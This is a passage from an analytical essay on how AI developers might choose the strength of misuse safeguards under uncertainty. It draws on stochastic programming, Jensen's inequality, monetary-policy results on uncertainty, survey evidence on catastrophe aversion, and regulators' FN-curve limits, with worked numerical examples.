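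The value of the stochastic solution, which goes back to *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs* (Birge, 1982), is operations researchers' standard measure of what a plug-in choice costs. It is the expected cost of the action that would be best if every unknown equalled its mean, minus the lowest expected cost of any available action. In the table, it is 32.5 − 9.6 = $22.9 million at the lowest price, and $4.4 million, $14.5 million and zero at the other prices. For the developer that plans for the median instead of the mean, the corresponding loss at the lowest price is $41.4 million.

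The name is a little misleading, because "solution" suggests that somebody has learned something new. The $22.9 million is what the developer gains by using the whole distribution it already has, without testing anything or finding out more about attackers. A value of zero doesn't mean that uncertainty is harmless. At $8 million a day, the developer still doesn't know who will attack and still faces an expected cost of $100 million.

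### Average cost and the best choice are different questions

Savage's phrase "the flaw of averages" refers to plans that assume average conditions. In his main example, a product manager expects annual demand for a new microchip to be between 50,000 and 150,000 units. His boss wants one number, so he gives the average, 100,000. The boss plans a factory of that size, calculates a profit of $10 million and tells the board to expect that profit on average. The actual average will be lower, because profit falls if demand is below 100,000, but the factory can't make more chips if demand is above it.

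Suppose the factory can make 100,000 chips and earns $100 on each one it sells, and demand is equally likely to be 50,000 or 150,000 chips. Before subtracting the cost of the factory itself, it earns $5 million if demand is low and $10 million if demand is high, an average of $7.5 million. If demand were instead certain to be the average, 100,000 chips, the factory would earn $10 million.

The mathematics behind this is Jensen's inequality. If g is a convex function and X is an uncertain quantity, then

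E[g(X)] ≥ g(E[X]),

so the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. For a concave function, one that flattens out as X grows, the inequality runs the other way. The factory's earnings rise with demand and then stay flat, which makes them concave. The Jensen gap, the difference between the two sides, is 7.5 − 10 = −$2.5 million. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Sam Savage And His War Against Averages* (2009) gives the popular version, that models based on average assumptions are wrong on average, and attributes it to Jensen. That is too strong. If g is a straight line, the gap is zero and the average assumption does no harm.

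Jensen's inequality compares two figures for the same factory, so it doesn't show whether the factory is the right size. If each unit of capacity costs $20, a factory for 100,000 chips makes $7.5 million − $2 million = $5.5 million on average, while one for 150,000 makes $10 million − $3 million = $7 million, so the boss should build bigger. If capacity costs $60 a unit, the factory for 100,000 makes $1.5 million and one for 50,000 makes $2 million, so he should build smaller. The Jensen gap at 100,000 is −$2.5 million in both cases.

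In a later article with the same title, Savage (2002) describes a company that stocks 5,000 doses of a perishable antibiotic every month because average demand is 5,000. Here too, the company can't work out whether to stock more or fewer doses just from knowing that its average profit falls short of its forecast. To decide, it has to compare what it loses on a dose that spoils with what it loses on a customer who goes without.

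The gap does matter for the choice of a safeguard, though in a less direct way. For any strength s,

expected cost of s = cost of s against the average attacker + Jensen gap at s.

In the example with $0.1 million a day, the average attacker has 16.5 days. A 10-day safeguard doesn't stop this attacker, so its cost against him is $101 million. Its expected cost across all attackers is $51 million, so the gap between the expected cost and the cost against the average attacker is −$50 million. A 16.5-day safeguard costs only $1.6 million against the average attacker, and the gap is +$30.9 million. For a 66-day safeguard, the figures are $6.6 million and +$2.9 million. The gap changes sign because harm is a step function of R, zero up to s and $100 million beyond it, which is neither convex nor concave.

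If the gap were the same at every strength, it would add a constant to J(s) without moving its lowest point. The developer could then plan for the average attacker and still choose correctly, although it would misjudge the total cost. Whether the plug-in choice is a mistake therefore depends on how much the gap varies with strength, not on how large it is.

### When planning for the mean is right

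There is a well-known class of problems in which the gap really is constant. Suppose a developer has to decide how many hours of human review to schedule each day. The need is equally likely to be 60 hours or 140, and the loss is the square of the difference between the hours scheduled and the hours needed. If the developer schedules 100 hours, it misses by 40 either way and the loss is 1,600. If it schedules 110, it misses by 50 or 30, and the average loss is (2,500 + 900) / 2 = 1,700. In general, for n hours and a need of D,

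E[(n − D)²] = (n − E[D])² + Var(D).

The last term, the variance of the need, is the Jensen gap. It is 1,600 for every n, so the developer should schedule the average need.

Economists call this property certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon proved a version of it in 1956 for decisions that unfold over time. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that the best first step is the same as it would be if every uncertain element equalled its mean, provided that losses are quadratic, actions have linear effects and uncertainty is additive, meaning that random shocks add to the outcome without changing the effect of the action. QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence* tests this on a simulated system with random shocks ranging from zero to quite large. In its example, the best rule is to push back by about 52% of the system's current deviation. Larger shocks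 increase the expected loss but don't change this rule.

Scheduling reviewers may come close to meeting these conditions, but stopping attackers doesn't, because making a safeguard too weak is a far more expensive mistake than making it too strong. In the main example, a safeguard that is one day too strong wastes $0.1 million, while one that is a day too weak allows $100 million of harm.

Sometimes certainty equivalence fails even with quadratic losses. Tetlow (2018), in *The Monetary Policy Response to Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, studies a central bank that doesn't know how much of last year's inflation carries over into this year. The bank considers every fraction from 0.76 to 1 equally likely, so the mean is 0.88. If the true fraction is 1, an interest-rate rule designed for 0.88 does badly, and much worse than the rule the bank would have chosen had it known. If the true fraction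 is 0.76, the rule does almost as well as the one it would have chosen. Tetlow finds that the bank should set its rule as if the fraction were about 0.94.

The fraction multiplies past inflation, whereas Simon and Theil's conditions require the uncertainty to be only additive. Tetlow's guesses are symmetric around 0.88, but wrong guesses do more damage on one side, so he plans for a single number shifted towards that side. The developer can also plan for a single attacker, since a 66-day safeguard is exactly what it would build for an attacker with 66 days, who is at the 97th percentile. But it can identify that attacker only after it has done the averaging. At $5 million a day, the attacker to plan for is at about the 40th percentile.

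### Uncertainty about what the safeguard itself does

A developer can also be unsure how well its own safeguard will work. Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967) analyzed a similar problem in economics. It showed that when governments don't know how strongly the economy will respond to a policy, the best policy differs significantly from the one they would choose if they knew.

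Suppose a developer expects 100 harmful requests a day and wants its classifier to block 100 requests. It can choose any strictness u, and each unit of strictness blocks 10 requests on average. Blocking too few requests lets harm through and blocking too many annoys customers, so the loss is the square of the difference between 100 and the number blocked. If the developer knew that each unit blocks 10 requests, it would set u = 10. Now suppose each unit is equally likely to block 5 or 15. At u = 10, the classifier blocks 50 or 150 requests, which is 50 away from the target either way, so the average loss is 2,500. At u = 8, it blocks 40 or 120, and the average loss is (3,600 + 400) / 2 = 2,000. No other setting has a lower average loss, so the developer should make the classifier less strict than it would if it knew how many requests each unit blocks.

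It should do less because every extra unit of strictness widens the range of outcomes. At u = 8 the two possibilities are 80 requests apart, and at u = 10 they are 100 apart. The Jensen gap therefore grows with u, where in the scheduling example it stayed fixed. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, gives the general formula: take the action that would be right under certainty and multiply it by

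1 / (1 + v²),

where v is the standard deviation of the action's effect divided by its mean. In the example v is 5/10 = 0.5, and the factor is 0.8. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, the factor is one half. Central bankers took the result to heart as a reason for moving interest rates cautiously.

Brainard also found that when several instruments are available, it is generally best to use all of them, even if there is only one target. If the developer has two such classifiers, equally uncertain and with independent errors, using only one gives a lowest average loss of 2,000. Setting both to a strictness of about 4.4, so that the amounts they block add up, reduces the average loss to 1,111, because when one blocks less than expected, the other often makes up for it. If the developer knew exactly how well each classifier worked, the second would add nothing. The advantage also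 disappears if whatever weakens one classifier weakens the other equally.

Brainard's caution does not always carry over to stopping attackers. Suppose that when a developer aims for a strength of s days, the true strength could easily be 2.7 times higher or lower, with the same lognormal spread as the attackers' resources. An attacker gets through if their resources exceed the true strength. The two uncertainties combine into one with a log standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. In the main example, this raises the best strength to aim for from 66 days to 87, so the developer should do more because it is unsure that its safeguard works. But at $5 million a day, the best aim falls from 7.7 days to 5, which looks like Brainard's result.

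In Brainard's setting, overshooting the target is as bad as undershooting it, so a policy with erratic effects risks harm either way. In this model, by contrast, a safeguard that turns out stronger than planned costs the developer nothing extra, while one that turns out weaker may cost $100 million. Estimates based on paid testers leave a lot of uncertainty about how strong a safeguard will turn out to be.

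Brainard's principle does not always hold in monetary policy either. In Tetlow's analysis, a central bank should respond more strongly to inflation because of its uncertainty. Research from the Banque de France finds that caution can defeat itself when people anticipate it. If a central bank reacts weakly, people expect more inflation, and in the simplest case the bank ends up having to act just as strongly, with inflation further from its target. Attackers can also anticipate a developer's choices.

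### The case for a single number

Many people would defend the plug-in choice on practical grounds, since a single typical attacker is easier to explain to a board or a regulator than a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1. Savage's boss has a point when he says that he can't ask his production staff for a factory with a capacity of between 50,000 and 150,000 units, because they have to build it at a specific size.

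The full calculation can be infeasible for larger problems. Maggioni and Wallace (2012), in *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming*, observe that people replace uncertain quantities with their means because realistic stochastic programming problems are usually hard to solve otherwise. Simple rules can also protect against overconfidence. According to a Federal Reserve speech, Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate, partly to avoid the hubris of fine-tuning an economy that nobody understood well enough. The speaker added that Friedman was right about uncertainty, but his particular rule fared less well.

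None of this is a reason to prefer the median or the mean to any other number. A rule of stopping an attacker with 66 days would be just as simple. The difficulty of the calculation is a weak excuse here, because the stopping model takes one equation. Developers who simulate attacks as Murray and colleagues do already have the thousands of draws they need to average over.

The best summary number depends on the decision. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, points out that statisticians usually choose the mean or the median out of tradition and convenience. These minimise a prediction's squared and absolute error, respectively, but he notes that either error may be unrelated to the losses in a real decision. In his example, a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively should treat if the probability of illness exceeds a threshold.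 That threshold depends on the consequences of undertreating a sick patient and overtreating a healthy one, and may be far from 50%.

Strengthening a safeguard from 10 days to 66 helps only if the attacker has between 10 and 66 days. The chance of that is 47%, so the extra strength is slightly more likely to be wasted than to help. But it costs $5.6 million and the attack would cost $100 million, so it is worth buying whenever the chance that it helps exceeds 5.6%.

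Manski accepts that finding the best rule is often impossible, and he doesn't object to simple rules as such. He asks people to check how a rule performs in every state of the world they consider possible, including those in which their model is wrong. The 66-day safeguard needs the same check because it is also a kind of plug-in choice, which assumes a median of 10 days and a log standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true median could instead be 2.5 or 40 days.

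| True median (days) | Expected cost of 10 days' strength ($m) | Expected cost of 66 days' strength ($m) | Best strength and its expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 26 days, $3.6m |
| 10 | 51.0 | 9.6 | 66 days, $9.6m |
| 40 | 92.7 | 37.2 | 157 days, $24.3m |

The 66-day safeguard is worse than the best choice in two of the three cases, by up to about $13 million, but it beats the 10-day safeguard in all three. If the developer considers the three medians equally likely, it should also average over them instead of picking the middle one. The best strength is then about 98 days, with an expected cost of about $16 million, compared with about $18 million for the 66-day safeguard.

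Manipulation is a more serious worry. An employee who wants the model released quickly could bias an estimate, and an outsider may find it easier to check an estimate for the typical attacker than one for the rarest few per cent, for whom there is almost no evidence. I know of no data on which kind of estimate people distort more.

In the stopping model, suppose the employee persuades everyone that the median is 5 days when it is really 10. A developer that plans for the median builds 5 days of strength, and the error raises its true expected cost from $51 million to $76 million. A developer that minimises expected cost builds 42 days of strength, and the error raises its true expected cost from $9.6 million to $11.8 million.

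The employee could instead misstate the tail by claiming a log standard deviation of 0.5, which would affect only the developer that uses the whole distribution. That developer would build a 35-day safeguard, at a true expected cost of $14 million. This is worse than the result of the false median, so the method is more vulnerable to a false tail, but it is still much better than the $51 million that the plug-in choice costs with honest estimates. To make the expected-cost method choose a 10-day safeguard by misstating only the median, the employee would have to claim that half of all attackers can spend less than 16 hours.

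## How the choice changes when harm grows faster than severity

In the stopping model, every successful attack does $100 million of harm, whether the attacker had 70 days or 700. That is unlikely to be true, because attackers with more time and money can usually attempt bigger attacks, and a bigger attack can do more harm for each person injured or computer disabled. For example, an attack may injure more people than the hospitals can treat. The greater harm can also be a value judgement, if people think that a hundred deaths in one day are worse than a hundred deaths spread over a year.

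### How large attacks do extra damage

Suppose a region has 100 spare intensive-care beds, and an injured person has a 10% chance of dying with a bed and a 50% chance without one. An attack that injures 100 people kills 10. An attack that injures 200 kills 10 + 50 = 60, so twice the injuries cause six times the deaths. If an attack is equally likely to injure 50 people or 150, it kills (5 + 35) / 2 = 20 on average, although an attack that injures the average number, 100, kills only 10.

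A region could buy more hospital beds, but buying enough for every conceivable disaster would be wasteful. In *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch policy towards industrial accidents and floods, Jongejan (2008) argues that planners should decide how often they are willing to let emergency capacity fall short. If they follow this advice, some attacks will still overwhelm the hospitals.

Contagion works differently, because it makes the attack larger. If each newly infected computer infects two more an hour later, a malicious program spreads from one computer to 2,046 others in ten hours. If each infects three, it spreads to 88,572. A 50% increase in the number of computers each machine infects therefore causes about 43 times the damage, even if the harm per computer stays the same.

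Losses can also cascade when things depend on each other. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012), a consultancy's paper on the chemical industry, points out that losing ten pumps in one accident can cost more than losing them separately, because the plant can't keep running. Jongejan notes that people who cannot buy full insurance at a fair price also typically bear a cost above their expected loss, and that large floods are hard to insure in the Netherlands, partly because so many losses come at once. An attack on software that thousands of companies share might be hard to insure for the same reason.

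Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, test whether a disaster reduces a population more over time than the same number of deaths spread over many years. It could, because people who die at the start cannot have children later. The effect would be small for an attack that kills 50 people, but it matters a great deal for one that could kill most of a population.

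### Whether people think many deaths at once are worse

The US president and vice-president don't travel on the same plane. If each flight has a 1% chance of crashing, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 whether they fly together or apart. Flying together carries a 1% chance of losing both, while flying apart carries a 1.98% chance of losing one and a 0.01% chance of losing both. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out risk when the expected number of deaths is equal. The president's staff show this preference. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should be encouraged to fly together, because few would then be left to grieve.

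Of the 19 survey results in Rheinberger and Treich's table, 13 found that people preferred the more catastrophic risk, 3 found that they preferred the less catastrophic one, and 3 were mixed. These results mostly contradict regulators' long-standing assumption that the public is averse to catastrophes. In 1975, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did much more damage in total.

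In one of these surveys, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were. In another, high-ranking French officials were strongly averse to large accidents, but only 22 took part, and they may have been thinking about being held accountable because they were responsible for local safety.

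Some researchers have estimated an exponent from such choices. If people treat an accident that kills d people as d^γ times as bad as one that kills a single person, γ = 1 means that every death counts the same and γ above 1 means aversion to catastrophe. Rheinberger found γ = 0.84 in a study of Swiss-style trade-offs between the frequency and size of road accidents. At that value, an accident that kills 100 people would count as much as about 48 accidents that kill one person each.

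These findings may reflect psychology more than considered values. People struggle to feel the difference between 1,000 deaths and 10,000, an effect psychologists call psychophysical numbing. *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, by Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues, looks for a similar pattern in news articles and social media posts. Wording also affects people's choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% preferred a certain outcome to a gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but 78% preferred the gamble when they were described in terms of deaths.

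Some of the surveys also measure something other than attitudes to catastrophe. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. All but one chose to give everyone a small dose, which would leave each islander with a 10% chance of dying. The alternative was to give half of them a double dose, which would leave that half with a 5% chance and the rest with 15%. Rheinberger and Treich count the choice as accepting catastrophe, because the equal split has the more variable death toll. But the variances are nearly equal, at 9 and 8.75, and the participants also said that the equal split was fairer, so they probably chose it for its fairness.

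Most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 people, and respondents did not have to consider what safety costs. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about how people would weigh an attack that kills 100,000, but they undermine the claim that the public wants regulators to give extra weight to large accidents.

### Counting the same effect twice

Sunstein, a legal scholar, asks readers to compare a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would deal with the first danger before the second, because losing two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He is surely right, but much of the difference comes from physical consequences. A country that lost two-thirds of its people would also lose most of its doctors, farmers and engineers, and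 many survivors would die or live in misery. A developer that estimates those consequences properly has already counted this part of the difference.

An analyst may then count the same effect twice. In the example with 100 spare beds, an attack that injures 200 people kills six times as many as one that injures 100. If the analyst squares the number of deaths because large attacks overwhelm hospitals, the larger attack counts as 36 times as bad, even though the death counts already include the effect of the bed shortage.

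Primatech suggests including effects such as the plant's lost production in the estimate of damage. This is a good rule for developers, because people can check claims about beds or production against evidence, whereas someone could choose an exponent of 2 for almost any reason without stating it. The harm function should then cover only effects that the severity estimate leaves out.

### How much a curved harm function adds

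Modeling harm as a power function of severity makes the effect easy to calculate. An attack of severity x does harm k x^p, where k is a constant. If p = 1, harm is proportional to severity. If p = 2, doubling the severity quadruples the harm. If p = 0, every attack does the same harm, as in the original stopping model.

Suppose x follows a lognormal distribution with median m and log standard deviation σ. Raising x to the power p multiplies its logarithm by p, so x^p is also lognormal, with median m^p and log standard deviation pσ. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times the exponential of half the square of its log standard deviation, which gives

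E[k x^p] = k m^p × exp(p²σ²/2).

An attack of median severity does harm k m^p, and mean harm is exp(p²σ²/2) times as large. An attack of mean severity does harm k m^p × exp(pσ²/2), and mean harm is exp(p(p − 1)σ²/2) times as large. When p = 1, this second factor equals 1 because a linear harm function has no Jensen gap.

| Spread of severity σ | Mean harm ÷ harm at mean severity (p = 2) | Mean harm ÷ harm at median severity (p = 2) |
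|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.6 | 13 | 167 |

The smallest spread, 0.32, matches the interval around the uplift trial's central estimate. The largest matches a quantity whose 95th percentile is about 200 times its 5th, like annual ransomware harm in the simulated experts' estimates. A developer who assumes a typical attack will be wrong by about a fifth with the smallest spread, but with the largest, the typical attack gives almost no idea of the average.

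These factors can decide whether a safeguard is worth buying. Suppose there is one attack a year, the median attack does $10 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would stop half of all attacks at random. If every attack did the median harm, the safeguard would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year, which is less than it costs. If p = 2 and σ = 1, expected harm is $74 million a year and the safeguard prevents $37 million of it, so it is worth buying. If σ = 0.32 instead, it prevents about $6 million and is not worth buying.

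Because σ is squared inside an exponential, a small error in σ can change the result a lot. Raising σ from 1 to 1.2 raises the factor at the median from 7.4 to 17.8. When severity is squared, the lognormal distribution still gives a finite answer, but some distributions with heavier tails do not.

### Stronger attackers who do more harm

In the stopping model, suppose an attacker who has r days and gets past the safeguard does 100 × (r/10)^p million dollars of harm. An attacker with 10 days does $100 million of harm whatever p is. An attacker with 100 days does $100 million if p = 0, $1 billion if p = 1 and $10 billion if p = 2. If severity grows as r^a and harm grows as severity to the power b, then p = ab. For example, p = 2 if attackers with twice the time cause four times the casualties and each casualty is equally bad.

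As before, the developer should add strength until another day costs as much as the harm it prevents:

c = 100 × (s/10)^p × f(s).

If attackers' resources and the price of $0.1 million a day stay the same, and x is now the logarithm of s/10, this becomes x² − 2(p − 1)x = 7.37. The best strength is 66 days for p = 0, 151 days for p = 1 and 491 days for p = 2. The next table gives the expected cost, in millions of dollars, of choosing each strength when the true exponent is 0, 1 or 2.

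| True exponent p | 66 days | 151 days | 491 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 15.4 | 49.1 |
| 1 | 37 | 22 | 49 |
| 2 | 407 | 190 | 71 |

A developer that keeps the 66-day safeguard when harm grows with the square of attackers' resources (p = 2) pays $407 million instead of $71 million. The opposite mistake, building a 491-day safeguard when every attack does the same harm, costs $49 million instead of $9.6 million. If the developer considers the three exponents equally likely, its best choice is a safeguard of about 330 days, with an expected cost of about $50 million. That safeguard is much stronger than the 151-day one it would choose for the middle exponent, because most of the harm it is trying to prevent would occur if p = 2.

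Using one average damage figure for all attackers, as Clymer and colleagues do, can lead a developer to choose too weak a safeguard. With p = 1 and no safeguard, successful attacks do $165 million of harm on average. A developer that used this figure for every attacker would choose a strength of about 79 days instead of 151. A single figure makes strong safeguards look better than they are, as the first section explained, but it also understates the value of one more day of strength. The attacker whom the 80th day stops would do about $800 million of harm, nearly five times the average.

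A steeper harm function can make the best safeguard weaker or stronger. If each day of strength costs $5 million, the best strength is 7.7 days for p = 0, zero for p = 1 and 57 days for p = 2. When p = 1, weak attackers do too little harm to be worth stopping at that price, and strong attackers are too expensive to stop. When p = 2, strong attackers do enough harm that stopping more of them is barely worthwhile, and the 57-day safeguard saves only about $9 million on an expected harm of $739 million.

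The 491-day answer also depends on attackers nobody has observed. Only about one attacker in 20,000 has more than 491 days, and under the formula each of them would do at least $241 billion of harm. A developer has no evidence that harm still grows with the square of resources at that scale.

### When the ranking of safeguards changes

So far the developer has been choosing how much of one safeguard to buy. If it must choose between different kinds of safeguard, the shape of the harm function can reverse their ranking.

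Suppose attack severity is lognormally distributed with σ = 1. Broad refusal training stops half of attacks, regardless of severity. Another safeguard that costs the same, perhaps strict access rules for the model's most dangerous abilities, stops only the most severe 10% of attacks.

| Exponent p | Harm removed by stopping every second attack | Harm removed by stopping the most severe tenth |
|---|---|---|
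| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.84 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% |

Refusal training is better if harm is proportional to severity (p = 1), but the access rules are much better if harm grows with the square of severity (p = 2). The two are equally good when the exponent p is about 1.28, so the developer only needs to know whether p is above or below that. The choice also depends on how much severity varies between attacks. With σ = 0.32, the most severe tenth of attacks accounts for 17% of the harm if p = 1 and 26% if p = 2, so stopping half of all attacks is better than stopping only that tenth in both cases.

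A safeguard that lets every attack through at half its severity removes 50% of the harm if p = 1 and 75% if p = 2, almost as much as stopping the most severe tenth of attacks. So when harm grows with the square of severity, making attacks less severe is worthwhile even if the developer can't prevent them.

Industrial engineers face a similar choice between designs. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, a steep limit on large accidents favours plants with less potential for them. That may be the right preference, but the engineers should know that it results from the steepness of the limit.

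### When harm levels off

Harm can't grow without limit. A self-copying program runs out of vulnerable computers, and an attack on a company can't destroy much more than the company and whatever depends on it.

If p = 2 in the stopping model but no attack can do more than $10 billion of harm, the amount done by an attacker with 100 days, the best strength falls from 491 days to 244, at an expected cost of $31 million. With a ceiling of $1 billion, it falls to 135 days, the same as if every successful attack did $1 billion of harm. Once the safeguard is strong enough that everyone who gets past it does the maximum harm, the exponent no longer affects the choice. A developer would therefore learn more from estimating the most harm an attack could do than from working out whether p is 1.5 or 2.

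When the exponent is below 1, harm grows more and more slowly as severity rises but never reaches a ceiling. With p = 0.5 and σ = 1, mean harm is 12% lower than the harm from an attack of mean severity but 13% higher than the harm from an attack of median severity. The first gap is the reverse of the usual Jensen gap for p above 1, because the function is now concave. A developer that plans for the mean attack would overestimate mean harm, while one that plans for the median attack would underestimate it, though by much less than with p = 2.

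The modest levelling-off in the road survey would barely affect the developer's choice. If deaths are proportional to attackers' days and the developer values them with an exponent of 0.84, its best strength is 129 days instead of 151. If every death actually counts equally, choosing 129 days raises the expected cost by only about $0.5 million. Whether the exponent is 0.84 or 1 therefore matters much less than whether some physical process makes the true exponent 2.

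Many real harm functions are probably S-shaped, with harm growing slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. In the earlier example, an attack on v hospitals does harm of v². Suppose that harm stops rising at 100 because the region has only ten hospitals with emergency departments. Uncertainty about small attacks still raises expected harm, but uncertainty about large attacks can lower it. An attack equally likely to hit 8 hospitals or 16 does average harm of 82, compared with 100 for an attack certain to hit 12.

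With the same curve, the benefit of a safeguard depends on how large the attack would have been without it. Shrinking an attack from 16 hospitals to 12 prevents no harm. Shrinking it from 12 to 8 prevents 36 units of harm, from 8 to 4 prevents 48, and from 4 to none prevents 16. A developer that tried a small improvement against very large attacks might wrongly conclude that such safeguards are useless, even though a larger improvement would have prevented most of the harm.

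### Limits on accidents by number of deaths

Regulators of dangerous industries had to decide how to treat large accidents long before AI developers did. Their usual tool is the FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and a site is unacceptable if any part of its curve lies above the limit. The limit generally has the form

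F(n) ≤ C / n^α,

where C is the highest allowed frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α is the steepness of the line, because on a graph with logarithmic scales the line has slope −α.

With a slope of −1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that every point on this line has the same product of frequency and deaths, so engineers call the slope risk-neutral. With a slope of −2, those accidents must be a hundred times rarer, and *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook, calls such a limit risk-averse. The Netherlands uses a slope of −2 for industrial installations, with C = 1 in 1,000 a year, according to *Flood risk evaluation*, another teaching text. Accidents that kill 10 or more people may then happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and those that kill 100 or more no more than once in 10 million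 years.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set a single point instead. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch formula gives 1 in 2.5 million for the same number of deaths, which is 500 times stricter. The comparison is a little unfair because British sites below the limit must still reduce their risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but differences in how the two countries use their limits can't easily explain a factor of 500.

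The British limit is based on a political judgement. HSE derived it from a study of chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged "just tolerable" after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, so an AI developer has little reason to adopt it. Standards can also differ within one country. Jongejan found that Dutch limits for industry give extra weight to large numbers of deaths, while the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences value each death equally.

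Evans and Verlander (1997) object in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that comparing a site's curve with a limit line takes into account only the point where the curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Suppose the limit is F(n) ≤ 1/n, where F(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people. One site has an accident that kills exactly 10 people once every ten years, so its curve touches the limit and it kills one person a year on average. Another has accidents of every size up to 100 deaths, and its curve runs along the limit. It kills 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2 people a year on average. Both sites just meet the limit, so the method rates them as equally good.

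Their more serious complaint is that limit lines give inconsistent answers. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives the example of one system that kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 a year and another that kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01 a year. Both are exactly on the limit, which allows accidents that kill n or more people 1/n times a year. If a regulator treats them as one system, it should add their limits, giving 2/n, and the combined system should also be on the limit. But accidents that kill 10 or more now happen 0.11 times a year against a limit of 0.2, which is 55% of what the regulator allows. Accidents that kill 100 or more are at 50%. The combined system seems to be well within the limit, although neither of its parts has become safer.

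A developer could exploit this by grouping its products in the way that makes them look safest. Expected harm avoids this problem because it adds up across systems. In the example, each system kills one person a year on average and together they kill two, so if each exactly meets a limit of one death, the pair exactly meets a limit of two. Evans and Verlander therefore recommend minimising expected disutility, the average harm as measured by the regulator's harm function. A regulator that dislikes large accidents can still consistently use d² as its harm function.

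Regulators often use a limit line to discard intolerable options and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest, so its defenders can reply that it isn't meant to choose the best option. HSE acknowledges the method's drawbacks but calls it a helpful tool "in the absence of much else". This is a reasonable defence of a rough filter, but the inconsistency remains, because a filter that depends on how somebody groups the systems can discard the wrong options.

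Expected disutility has problems too. A regulator has to estimate the whole FN curve to calculate it, and Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, emphasises how uncertain these curves usually are. The frequencies of the largest accidents are the least certain, and they matter most when the harm function is steep. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argue in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that no function of the number of deaths is good enough, because people also treat an accident as a sign of what may come. An accident that kills nobody can have enormous consequences if it convinces people that worse ones are likely. A developer can also suffer large losses without an attack, as Anthropic did when the US government restricted Fable 5.

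### The case for valuing every death equally

If harm grows with the square of the number of deaths, an accident that kills 100 people counts as 10,000 and one that kills 99 counts as 9,801. Saving one person from the larger accident is therefore worth 199, while saving someone who would have died alone is worth 1. A rescuer who followed this rule would save that one person over 198 people who would each have died alone. An exponent of 0.84 has the reverse problem, because saving someone who would have died alone is then worth about two and a half times as much as saving one of 100 people in the same accident. Under both rules, the value of saving a person depends on how many others die in the same accident, and it is hard to think of a way to justify that to the victims who count for less.

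Aversion to catastrophe also conflicts with fairness. Suppose two people each have an independent 50% chance of dying. One death is expected, and there is a 25% chance that both die. The only way to rule out both dying while still expecting one death is to ensure that exactly one of them dies, for instance by giving one person the whole risk. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that a society that cares about avoiding catastrophes must give up something else it values. They also note that ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives catastrophes no extra weight, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life.

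But many people believe that some outcomes are too terrible to risk. HSE says that society finds certain risks unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. *COMAH Safety Reports*, HSE's guidance on safety reports for hazardous sites, also says that inspectors should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when judging whether a safety measure costs too much. An elected government may be entitled to act on such a view even if no formula justifies it. A company has a weaker claim to do so on the public's behalf, particularly when the surveys suggest that most people don't share the view.

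Even if a developer values all deaths equally, an attack that directly kills a million people could easily be many millions of times as bad as one that kills one person. This is because the developer should also count the deaths that follow when hospitals close, food runs short or governments collapse.

Human extinction is the extreme case. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the benefit of preventing it in 2100 at $336 quadrillion by multiplying 12 billion people by $28 million each. US environmental regulators used about $8 million per life when Rheinberger and Treich were writing, and Posner chose a higher figure to reflect the horror of extinction. But his total includes only the people alive in 2100. If later generations count equally, extinction is far worse than his estimate, even without an exponent that makes harm grow faster than severity.

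## When rare extreme outcomes dominate the average

If severity is lognormal, expected harm is finite however steeply harm grows, because very large attacks become rare faster than their harm increases. Some kinds of damage may have a heavier tail, and the calculated expected harm can then be infinite. No real attack can do infinite harm, so a developer who gets this result has to work out what limits the harm in practice. The limit the developer chooses can affect the choice of safeguard more than anything else in the calculation.

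### Pareto tails

Severity X has a Pareto distribution, also known as a power law, if the chance of exceeding any size x above a minimum m is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α.

The tail exponent α measures how quickly attacks become rarer as their size increases. If α = 1, attacks ten times as large are ten times rarer, and if α = 2, they are a hundred times rarer.

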